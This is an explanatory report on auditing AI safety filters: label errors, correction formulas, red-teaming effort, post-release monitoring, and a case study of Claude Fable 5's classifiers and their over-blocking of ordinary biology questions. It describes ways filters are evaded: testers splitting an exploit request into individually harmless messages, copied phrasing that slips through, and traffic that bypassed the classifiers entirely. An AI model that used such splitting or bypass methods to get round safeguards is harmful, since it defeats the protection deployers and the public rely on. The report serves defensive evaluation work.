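Anyone who labels messages, whether a person or a language model, can make the same two errors as the filter. Let s be the labeller's sensitivity (its recall) and f its false-positive rate. Dobi and colleagues, who measure forbidden content at Pinterest, express the share of items labelled harmful as

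measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

When harm is rare, a labeller's false positives can be as numerous as its true positives. Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% reads all 1,000,000 of the example service's daily messages. It finds 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages but also labels 999 harmless ones as harmful, so the measured prevalence is 0.19% instead of 0.1%. Weapons requests make up only 0.005% of traffic, or 50 messages a day. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of other messages as weapons requests, it produces about 1,000 false positives, or 20 for each real request.

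Low sensitivity distorts measured prevalence less. If the labeller recognised only half of the harmful messages, the measured figure would be 0.15%, which happens to be closer to the true prevalence. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling model mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

The distortion is much greater for misses than for false blocks. If the labeller makes errors at the same rates on blocked and passed messages, an audit of the example filter would give these results:

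| | True value | According to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed | 110 | 1,093 |
| Harmful messages caught | 890 | 806 |
| Miss rate | 11% | 58% |
| False-block rate | 0.50% | 0.51% |

Almost all the apparent misses are harmless messages that the filter was right to let through.

The simplest remedy is to have an expert recheck every message the labeller marks as harmful. In a random sample of 10,000 passed messages, this labeller would mark about 11 as harmful, ten of them wrongly, and an expert could quickly check them all. The count would still be about 10% too low on average, because the recheck doesn't recover harmful messages that the labeller called harmless, but this error is far smaller than the one the recheck removes.

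### Correcting for known error rates

An auditor who knows s and f can also solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it with specificity, which is 1 − f:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

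*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models used as labellers, and adds a confidence interval.

The correction is exact if the error rates are exact, but an auditor has to estimate them. For weapons requests at the example service, the labeller's measured rate would be 0.1045%. Suppose the auditor tests the labeller on 5,000 messages known to be harmless. One wrong label more or fewer changes the answer completely:

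| Wrongly marked, out of 5,000 | Estimated f | Corrected rate of weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.027% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.005% (the true rate) |
| 6 | 0.12% | −0.017% |

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this formula often gives negative estimates. They also criticise the usual practice of treating a test's error rates as known. Edwards and colleagues account for uncertainty in those rates in an example from a health survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, which is based on only 32 people without HIV. For a rare harm, the auditor should likewise devote most of the checking budget to messages known to be harmless.

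The correction also becomes unstable when the labeller is barely better than chance. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J, and the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J². When J is zero, the labels contain no information about the true rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one labeller's J can differ greatly between the models it grades. A language model that graded answers to biology questions had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct the other's results can make the worse model look better. An auditor who compares two versions of a filter should therefore check the labeller separately on messages from each version. Prediction-powered inference, described in the last section, works better with a weak labeller, but it needs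 human labels from the same traffic.

If the labeller can't recognise a category, no formula will help. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language models that check AI agents' transactions, concludes that a reported rate near zero gives no information about the true rate when sensitivity is low. A labelling model that can't recognise weapons requests would report almost none, as the filter does.

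Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and corrects it when f reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate. Under that rule, the uncorrected figure for the example's weapons requests could be used only if f stayed below about one in 200,000. Showing that would require labeling about 600,000 harmless messages without a single error, so rechecking the positives is the only practical choice.

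### Wrong labels in calibration and test sets

Label errors also affect test sets that are supposed to contain only harmful examples. Suppose three of the 228 weapons requests in a test are harmless. A perfect filter would let those three through, appear to miss 1.3%, and get the verdict "not enough evidence" for a 2% limit. Before counting a miss against the filter, the auditor should have the label checked by someone who doesn't know the filter's decision.

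Random labeling errors in the calibration data usually make the threshold too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this with a system that answers questions only when it is confident enough. When the researchers randomly flipped 10% of the calibration labels, the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, but the system stopped exceeding its error limit. A safety filter would similarly block more harmless messages.

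Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. If labellers consistently treat one kind of self-harm message as harmless, the calibration set won't contain those messages, and the filter can miss all of them while appearing to meet its floor.

### When people disagree about the policy

Many wrong labels reflect disagreement about what counts as unsafe under the policy. In *GLiGuard*, which presents a small open safety classifier, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) examined some of the classifier's apparent errors on five benchmarks. One prompt labelled safe was a request for help finding a hit man. Prompts labelled unsafe included a question about how to "wipe out the competition", a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's licence number, and the sentence "Yes, that is the one", which came from a longer conversation that the classifier never saw. In one benchmark, all the apparent misses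 they examined were people's accounts of their own injuries or self-harm, and whether such accounts are unsafe depends on the policy.

Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that their classifier's true false-positive rate is lower than the benchmarks suggest. Their examples are convincing, but they don't report how many labels were wrong. Developers who check only their own model's apparent errors can find only label mistakes whose correction improves its score, and will miss cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way. *CourtGuard* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports changing 14.67% of labels in one public dataset and 14.44% in another, each time with the agreement of three human auditors, but the audit focused on items where the researchers' own system disagreed with the label.

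*Paved with True Intents* (2026) gives better evidence because its relabeling changed labels in both directions. Annotators disagreed with the original labels on 27.5% of prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. On this dataset's test prompts, the F1 scores of the four best classifiers in Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison differ by at most 1.4 points. With labels this uncertain, that difference is too small to be a good basis for choosing between them.

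More labelling helps only with some disagreements. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

- **Labellers misunderstand the task.** In a set of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people, some raters marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Clearer instructions and quality checks can fix this.
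- **The policy is unclear.** Some raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't say whether that was acceptable. The policy's owner has to decide.
- **People have different values.** Demographic groups differed in which answers they considered unsafe. A majority vote hides such differences, so the deployer has to decide whose judgement counts.

### What double labelling and expert review can settle

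Having two people label each item independently exposes careless mistakes and shows where the policy is unclear. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 of the randomly chosen posts, settled 21 by discussion, and left ten to a third annotator. They also disagreed on 120 posts close to breaking the rules and 163 that Bluesky had moderated, but on none in a set of safe posts. Most disputes concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content. Labels are therefore least reliable for borderline messages, which are also most affected by small changes to a filter's threshold.

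Dobi and colleagues measured how much extra reviewers help, using labels settled by policy specialists as the reference. Compared with one reviewer, a majority vote of three raised recall by about 3 percentage points in both policy areas and cut the false-positive rate by 1.9 points in one and 1.3 in the other. A single reviewer's false-positive rate in the first area must therefore have been at least 1.9%, 19 times the 0.1% assumed above. The test items were probably harder than everyday messages, but an auditor should check whether reviewers achieve 0.1% before assuming it.

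Expert review can settle questions of fact, such as whether a description of symptoms suggests an immediate risk of suicide. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of mental-health crisis detection, a psychologist reviewed 131 of the 600 test items because the human labels differed from two language models' answers. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it misses any that the people and the models share.

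Medical researchers take more care when they recheck only disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compares a new test for respiratory infections with an established one. A third test matched the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers didn't change any results, partly because they had used the third test only where the first two disagreed. An auditor who asks an expert to recheck disputed labels should also give the expert a random sample of items on which everyone agreed.

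Some disputes will remain, and the auditor can check whether they matter by calculating the error rate twice. The example filter missed 16 of 300 harassment messages. Suppose the experts can't agree on 30 of the 300, including ten of the misses. If all 30 count as harmful, the miss rate is 5.3%, and if none do, it is 6 out of 270, or 2.2%. The filter meets its 10% limit either way. If it met the limit in only one of the calculations, the deployer would have to clarify the policy before anyone could say whether the filter passed.

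### Synthetic test prompts

For rare categories, most test examples will be synthetic, written for the test by specialists or language models. They can cover kinds of harm that might not appear in live traffic for months. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a systematic way to generate such examples, although its developers used the method mainly for training data. They divided their policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories and varied the style, level of detail and format of the prompts. For each harmful subcategory, they also wrote harmless prompts with similar vocabulary, such as questions about fire investigation to match arson. A test set built this way can measure both false positives and false negatives close to the policy line.

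Synthetic items come with labels because whoever requests them specifies their contents, but the labels still need checking. Five reviewers examined every item in *ATBench* (2026), a set of mostly generated records of AI agents at work. They changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but corrected 165 finer labels, such as the type of harm, in 129 records. A deployer with a separate floor for each category needs those finer labels to be right.

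A filter's miss rate on synthetic prompts can differ from its miss rate in live traffic, even when every label is correct. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of ten kinds of weapons request, and the filter misses all of one kind and none of the others. Its miss rate on the test is 10%. If half of the real requests are of the kind it misses, its miss rate in traffic is 50%. The auditor could reweight the test results to match live traffic, but would need to know how common the missed kind is, which the requests the filter catches don't show. Real users may also phrase requests differently from the specialists or language models that write test prompts. HaloGuard's developers based their generated prompts on the style of real text to narrow this gap.

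The auditor should therefore report synthetic and live results separately and compare them. If the new weapons classifier caught all 228 synthetic requests but missed four of 22 live ones, the synthetic test would be a poor predictor of performance on live traffic. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would miss four or more of 22 requests less than once in 1,000 such tests.

### Why a past miss rate doesn't hold against an attacker

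A miss rate is an average over the messages people sent. Someone who wants weapons instructions and gets a refusal can try again. If the filter missed 2% of attempts independently, that person would have a 51% chance of getting through at least once in 35 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. But the attempts aren't independent, because the attacker can learn from each refusal.

Other users can also copy a request that gets past the classifier. If the new classifier has a miss rate of 2%, it misses one of the service's 50 weapons requests a day. If 50 more people then send the request it missed, it misses 51 of 100, and its miss rate rises to 51% although the classifier hasn't changed. The confidence level doesn't protect against this, because the messages no longer resemble the ones tested.

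Harmless users adapt too. Someone whose medical question is blocked may reword it until the filter accepts it. If many users learn to avoid words that trigger the filter, the measured false-block rate will fall even though the filter still makes their questions harder to ask.

### What red-teaming shows

Red-teaming results record how hard testers tried and the worst failure they found. A successful attack proves that the filter has a weakness, but if every attack fails, testers have shown only that the filter withstood the attacks they tried.

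Red-teaming results therefore have to include how much effort the testers spent. For Anthropic's newest weapons safeguard, "one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours" is much more informative than "passed red-teaming". The results also need to include how many people took part, what expertise they had, and whether they could see the filter's scores or only its refusals. Two filters can be compared only if similar testers spent similar effort on each.

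Testing may guarantee little even when it finds no successful strategies. If testers find such strategies at a constant average rate, finding none in 500 hours is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of roughly one every 167 hours. At that rate, a hundred attackers who each spent ten hours would find about six on average. They could find more if they were more skilled than the testers or had new ideas.

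Red-team attempts aren't a representative sample, so a figure such as "blocks 98% of attacks" isn't a miss rate. The worst result is more useful, such as the largest share of forbidden questions that any single strategy got the system to answer.

### What a formal proof covers

A mathematical proof could in principle cover attacks that nobody has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, attempted this for three classifiers that they had trained themselves, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Such a classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, x, and its last layer converts them into a score:

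score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the constant b are fixed, and σ always rises as its input rises. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, with a lower and an upper limit in each dimension. To find the lowest score in the box, they took the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. The proof is exact and takes very little computing.

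All three classifiers failed, both with one box and with several smaller ones. A failure does not by itself show that a classifier would miss a real text, because the failing point in a box might not correspond to any possible text. The classifiers did miss some of the 10,000 texts, which scored far below the thresholds. Any box that contains a missed text is certain to fail, but ordinary testing would have found those misses.

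Passing would also have shown little, because the proof covers only the last layer and can't establish that a new harmful text will produce a point inside the box. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained the points for only 23% of the harmful texts not used to draw it, and an attacker needs just one text whose point falls outside. The 10,000 texts were machine-generated and all concerned toxicity, so the results don't extend to weapons or self-harm.

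Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated the share of each classifier's distribution that lay above its threshold. The shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. At a lower, more cautious threshold of 0.13, BERT's share rose to 100%. Because this figure describes the fitted curve rather than the texts themselves, it can be 100% even though one of the known toxic texts scored only 0.07.

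The ordinary tests used only 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful ones, which puts its miss rate at no more than 3%, with 95% confidence. The method is promising for checking one part of a classifier, but it can't yet replace a measured miss rate or red-teaming. Deployers who are offered a "formally verified" filter should ask which layers the proof covers and what share of new harmful messages falls inside the proven region.

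### Writing the requirement in two parts

A requirement for weapons should therefore set a limit on error rates in ordinary traffic and, separately, a level of attack that the system has to withstand. The example service could write it as follows, with the numbers for the attack test chosen for illustration:

| | Ordinary traffic | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Miss at most 2% of weapons requests; block at most 0.1% of harmless messages and 10% of legitimate questions on these subjects | No single strategy gets usable answers to more than two of ten forbidden questions |
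| Evidence | Live messages and synthetic examples, reported separately, at 99% confidence | At least 500 hours of attempts by ten or more independent testers, including weapons specialists |
| Conditions | Two labellers per item, with a specialist to settle disputes | The complete system, with the same access as a customer |
| What to report | Number of items and errors, with disputed items counted both ways | Hours spent, testers' expertise and the worst result, including strategies since fixed |

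The service has to pass both parts because a filter that resists 500 hours of attack might do so by blocking too many harmless questions, and one with a very low miss rate might fail as soon as someone tries to get past it. If the testers find a strategy that breaks the limit, the service should fix the weakness, have them search again, and recheck both error rates, which the fix may have changed.

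The amount of red-teaming should depend on the harm category. For weapons, one determined person could do enormous damage, so red-teaming should be long and include specialists. People in crisis are less likely to search systematically for a way past the self-harm filter, so the service could reasonably spend fewer hours attacking that filter and more checking labels with clinicians.

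## Keeping to the floors after release, with Claude Fable 5 as a case

Suppose the example service has repaired its filter and met every floor. The filter now misses 5% of harassment messages, 2% of self-harm messages and 2% of weapons requests. Those rates apply to the classifier, policy and traffic at the time of the tests, and all three can change after release. The service needs a way to notice such changes and a rule for responding to them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because the company retuned its classifiers twice in the three months after launch and published some figures each time.

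### What can change after release

The overall miss rate can change with the mix of harm, even if the filter's miss rate in each category stays the same. The repaired filter misses 41 of 1,000 harmful messages, or 4.1%. If harassment fell by half, the overall rate would drop to 3.6%, and the service might mistake this for an improvement in the filter.

New wording is more serious because it changes a category's own miss rate. Slang moves on, and people copy phrasing that gets through.

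A new policy changes what counts as an error. If the service decides to allow questions about drug doses, blocks that were correct under the old policy become false blocks, although the classifier is the same. The service has to relabel its test examples under the new policy before comparing error rates.

A classifier rented from a vendor can change without the deployer knowing. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from June 2026, warns that Anthropic's classifier runs on the company's servers and can change while the model stays the same.

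### A weekly monitoring routine

The example service could run these four checks. A route is any way messages can reach the model, such as the app, the API or an internal tool.

| What to check | Sample | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the classifier has changed | A fixed set of harmful and harmless examples, sent through every route each day | Any unplanned change in a decision |
| Whether messages reach the classifier | Messages answered and messages scored, counted separately for each route | Any lasting difference |
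| Self-harm misses (limit 5%) | 50 new labelled examples a week | 9 missed in one week, or 22 in four weeks |
| Harassment false blocks (limit 0.4%) | 400 blocked messages a week | Estimated rate above 0.425% |

The fixed set needs no new labels. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, a changed decision means someone has changed the system. But the set can't reveal new kinds of harm, so the service also needs fresh examples.

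The alarm levels allow for repeated testing. If the service tested at the usual 5% significance level each week, a filter exactly at its limit would set off two or three false alarms a year. With the Bonferroni correction for 52 weeks, each weekly chance of a false alarm should be around 1 in 1,000 or lower. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance of missing 9 or more of 50 examples is 0.08%, and the chance of missing 22 or more of 200 is 0.05%. Together, the two rules have at most about a 6% chance of causing a false alarm in a year.

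The one-week rule is for sudden failures. If the miss rate jumped to 30%, the rule would have a 98% chance of detecting it in the first week. The four-week rule has only about a 35% chance of detecting a rise to 10% in any one four-week period, so such a rise could go undetected for months. The service can shorten the delay only by labelling more examples.

For false blocks, the service needs to sample only blocked messages:

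false-block rate = blocked messages × harmless share of the sample / all harmless messages

The harassment filter blocks about 3,662 messages a day. If reviewers find that 328 of the 400 sampled messages are harmless, the rate is 3,662 × 0.82 / 999,000, or 0.30%, with a margin of error of about 0.014 points. The alarm level of 0.425% is three standard errors above the limit.

After an alarm, the service has to decide whether to roll back to the previous classifier and thresholds. It should run both versions on all the recent examples, including those the current version got right. If the previous version does clearly better and still meets both limits, the service should restore it the same day. If both versions do equally badly, the messages have probably changed and a rollback won't help. In that case, the service should temporarily lower the threshold and recalibrate on recent examples.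 For weapons, it should add restrictions as soon as an alarm sounds and look for the cause afterwards.

### Testing every retuning on both errors

Most retunings respond to complaints, and most complaints are about false blocks, so a team may measure only the error it set out to reduce. Suppose the service retunes its self-harm classifier and false flags fall from 0.75% to 0.4%. It then runs both versions on the same 400 new self-harm examples. The old version misses 8 and the retuned one misses 16.

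The old version's miss rate is at most 3.6% with 95% confidence, which meets the 5% limit. The retuned version's upper bound is about 6%, so there is no longer enough evidence that it meets the limit.

Using the same examples for both versions also makes the comparison more sensitive. Of the ten examples on which the versions disagree, the retuned version missed nine and the old version missed one. If the two were equally good, the retuned version would miss at least nine of the ten only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). The service should keep the old version until it has fixed the retuned one, even though users would have noticed only the improvement.

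### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Only vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and planned to improve their precision later.

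This was deliberate for biology. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched with "almost all biology queries blocked" and had expected many false positives. In the apps, a blocked request fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Through the API, the request failed unless the developer had set up a fallback.

At the same time, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Both statements can be true if people with biology questions make up only a small share of sessions. The figure also came from "early data", so it may not reflect the users who arrived after the launch.

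The choice of unit matters too, because a session can be one question or an agent's run of several hours with hundreds of tool calls, as Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Suppose a typical session has ten requests and a 5% chance of at least one fallback. If requests trigger the classifier independently, a run with 300 requests has a 79% chance.

Outside evaluators tested the subjects that Anthropic had chosen to block. As noted earlier, the blocks affected 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks and nearly 100% of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also describes the effect on scores. Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

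| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 points. Since the two science scores differ only on refused questions, Fable 5 must have refused at least that percentage of the science test. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

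The outside test from June shows which harmless questions were affected. It put 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
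| School mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall figure of 36% means little, because it depends on how many biology-related subjects the testers chose. The sample is also too small to show that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. But even with 15 questions, the true block rate for similar school biology questions was very probably above 80%.

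The computer security result seems to contradict Vals AI's. A likely explanation is that exam questions cover concepts, while Vals AI's tests included practical work.

Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz said the range of blocked biology questions was sometimes comically broad.

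Users could see those blocks, but the safeguard for frontier AI development at first worked without notifying them. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic changed this on 11 June after a backlash from researchers, so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Hidden blocks make monitoring harder because users can't report errors they don't know about.

The next day, Anthropic suspended access to the model after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The launch settings had therefore been in general use for only a few days. The model was available again by early August, when Anthropic announced its first major retuning.

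### The August and September retunings

Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests across its products. Anthropic also began sending blocked biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5.

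If the launch classifier and the new one caught the same harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and dangerous uses), at least 85% of the original fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The launch classifier's precision would then have been at most 15%.

However, the fall in fallbacks does not show whether the new classifier still catches the same harmful requests. Suppose there were 10,000 biology fallbacks a day at launch, 20 of them for harmful requests. A new classifier that cut fallbacks to 1,500 could catch all 20 or miss ten, and the reduction would be 85% either way. Anthropic checked for missed harmful requests but described the result only in words, saying that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

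Anthropic later described the same 85% differently. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure is a change in the number of fallbacks, which would normally differ from the change in a false-block rate given in September.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had new cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement's summary reports 60% fewer false positives, but its detailed text reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed users to search source code for vulnerabilities. The safeguards still redirected requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

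Suppose half of the earlier interventions concerned vulnerability searches in source code. Allowing those searches would remove 50 of every 100 interventions even if the classifier did not improve. To reach a 60% reduction, the classifier would need to remove only ten of the other 50, an improvement of 20%. A deployer can separate the effect of the policy change from that of the classifier's improvement by running the old and new classifiers on the same messages, labelled under the new policy.

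Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 comes closer to the test on both errors described above. For misses, Anthropic measured the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the classifiers flagged. It reports that they "fully saturate" this evaluation, meaning they flagged essentially every example. For false blocks, it took cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

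This is good evidence that the retuning reduced false blocks without a large loss of detection on known attacks. The evidence is weaker for each kind of attack, because the recall figure combines all the harmful categories. Another test compared vulnerability searches in source code with those in compiled programs, using traffic selected by Anthropic's monitoring probes. If the deployed safeguards rely on similar probes, the sample will contain few of the requests that the safeguards miss.

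Red-teaming exposed a weakness that a per-message miss rate wouldn't show. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no working exploit from it alone. In ten attempts, they split an attack into requests that were each harmless on their own and allowed by the policy, so a test that labels one message at a time would count every answer as correct. Four of those attempts produced a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model.

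### What Anthropic disclosed about each error

| | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 test episodes |
| Biology retuning, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session; fewer blocks on defensive work | Essentially all harmful cybersecurity examples flagged, across categories combined |

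The safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 episodes, and the 0.7% they missed is close to being a miss rate. But the episodes were repeated attempts at the same 41 software vulnerabilities, so they are much weaker evidence than 410 independent examples would be. The safeguards also took 27 turns on average to flag an episode, and the model could have given useful help before then. The table has no miss rate for biology, which Anthropic restricted most heavily.

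Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic charges users for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those about biology, distillation and frontier AI development. It explains that these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic evidently has enough data to rank its categories, although the page gives no rates. Biology's place in that group is a large change from June, but depends on counting blocks on dual-use research as correct.

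A count of fallbacks can also understate their effect because, according to the page, the rest of the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. A false block at the third message of a 20-message conversation can affect 18 messages. The classifiers also check files, web results and stored memory, so users may be blocked because of text they didn't write.

### Whether the false blocks were justified

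Anthropic bases its case on the size of the possible harm. Its tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Makers of live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biology users in the apps still got answers from Opus 4.8, the best general model Anthropic had offered them before, so they were little worse off than they would have been with a delay.

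The people who were blocked can reply that stopping questions about giraffes prevents no harm. Students, patients and doctors were blocked because of a danger that came from a few specialised subjects. API users who hadn't set up a fallback got a refusal whenever the classifier blocked them by mistake, and according to the outside test, one such error could halt a larger automated job. Professional biologists still can't rely on Fable, because the rules send much of virology, toxicology and drug design to a weaker model.

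Anthropic's argument is convincing for dual-use research, where a single miss could do great harm. For everyday biology, it justifies broad blocks only for as long as it takes to build a better classifier. The August retuning supports both sides, since Anthropic narrowed the blocks within two months, but the size of the reduction suggests that most were unnecessary.

There is little public evidence on how much misuse the blocks prevented. Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, all but one of which, a distillation case, involved its less capable models. This is consistent with effective safeguards, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and the company can report only the misuse it detects.

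A deployer in the same position could write the exception into its requirement. It might suspend the false-block limit for biology for eight weeks, then apply a limit of 10% on everyday questions, and require a named person to approve any extension. Users would then know when the broad blocks should end, and an auditor could check whether they had.

### Looser limits for verified professionals

Anthropic also offers looser safeguards to professionals it has vetted. Its Cyber Verification Program gives people who do defensive security work access to some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. In September, Anthropic planned to add Mythos models to the program. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, lets biologists use Mythos 5.1 for professional research while the other safeguards stay on. In June, Anthropic expected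 to admit some biologists within weeks. By September, it had enrolled the first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

Verification creates a user group with its own thresholds. The cost rule shows why this can make sense. The 0.1% threshold treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false block. If 0.2% of requests for a certain laboratory method come from people who intend harm, the filter should block every request for that method, because 0.2% is above the threshold.

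The safety of looser limits for verified users depends on how well the programme screens applicants. If it accepts 80% of genuine professionals but only 2% of malicious applicants, the odds of harm among verified users are 40 times lower. The chance that such a request is harmful then falls to about 0.005%, and the filter should allow it. If the programme accepts 40% of malicious applicants, the chance is still about 0.1%, which is at the threshold.

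The screening can make two kinds of error, admitting someone dangerous and rejecting a genuine professional, and a deployer should set a limit on each. Wrongful rejections may mostly affect independent researchers, small laboratories and people abroad, who find it harder to prove what they do.

### Traffic that never reached the classifiers

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a failure that retuning could not have fixed. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes it in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, but many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even a relatively unskilled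 attacker.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. That is reassuring, though a language model can also miss harmful messages.

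A test set can't reveal this kind of failure because every test example goes through the classifier. If c is the share of harmful messages that reach the classifier and m is its miss rate on them, then

system miss rate = 1 − c × (1 − m)

If a classifier misses 2% of the harmful messages it checks and another 10% of harmful messages bypass it, the system misses 11.8% overall. On the contractor platforms c was zero, so the system's miss rate was 100% regardless of the classifiers' test results. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is other gaps of the same kind. He adds that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have bypassed them instead.

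Two of the weekly checks are meant to catch this problem. Sending the fixed examples through every route, including internal and contractor accounts, would show that nothing was blocking them. Comparing the number of messages answered with the number scored would also expose the gap, if the two counts come from separate systems. Otherwise, the setting that turns off the classifier could also turn off the count.

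An unusually low number of flags should also set off an alarm, and the service should count missing data as zero flags. Sonnet 5's 1,197 transcripts over eleven months average about 25 a week. Red-teaming comes in bursts, so one quiet week on the contractor platforms might have meant nothing, but a month without a flag would have strongly suggested that the classifiers weren't running.

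## What laws and published safety reports say about error rates

Anthropic published no miss rate for Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, and the law leaves most such decisions to companies. Four sets of EU and UK rules on errors in automated detection ask companies to measure or disclose some error figures. None sets a maximum miss rate or false-block rate, or makes a company publish both rates for each category of harm.

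### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and other services that carry users' content. Article 15 requires these services to publish a report at least once a year, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation. Most micro and small companies are exempt. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. Article 42 also requires them to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language.

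How far the DSA covers chatbots is unsettled. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists reports from social networks, shops and search engines, but none from a standalone chatbot. The example service may therefore fall outside the law, although the official reporting templates are still a useful guide.

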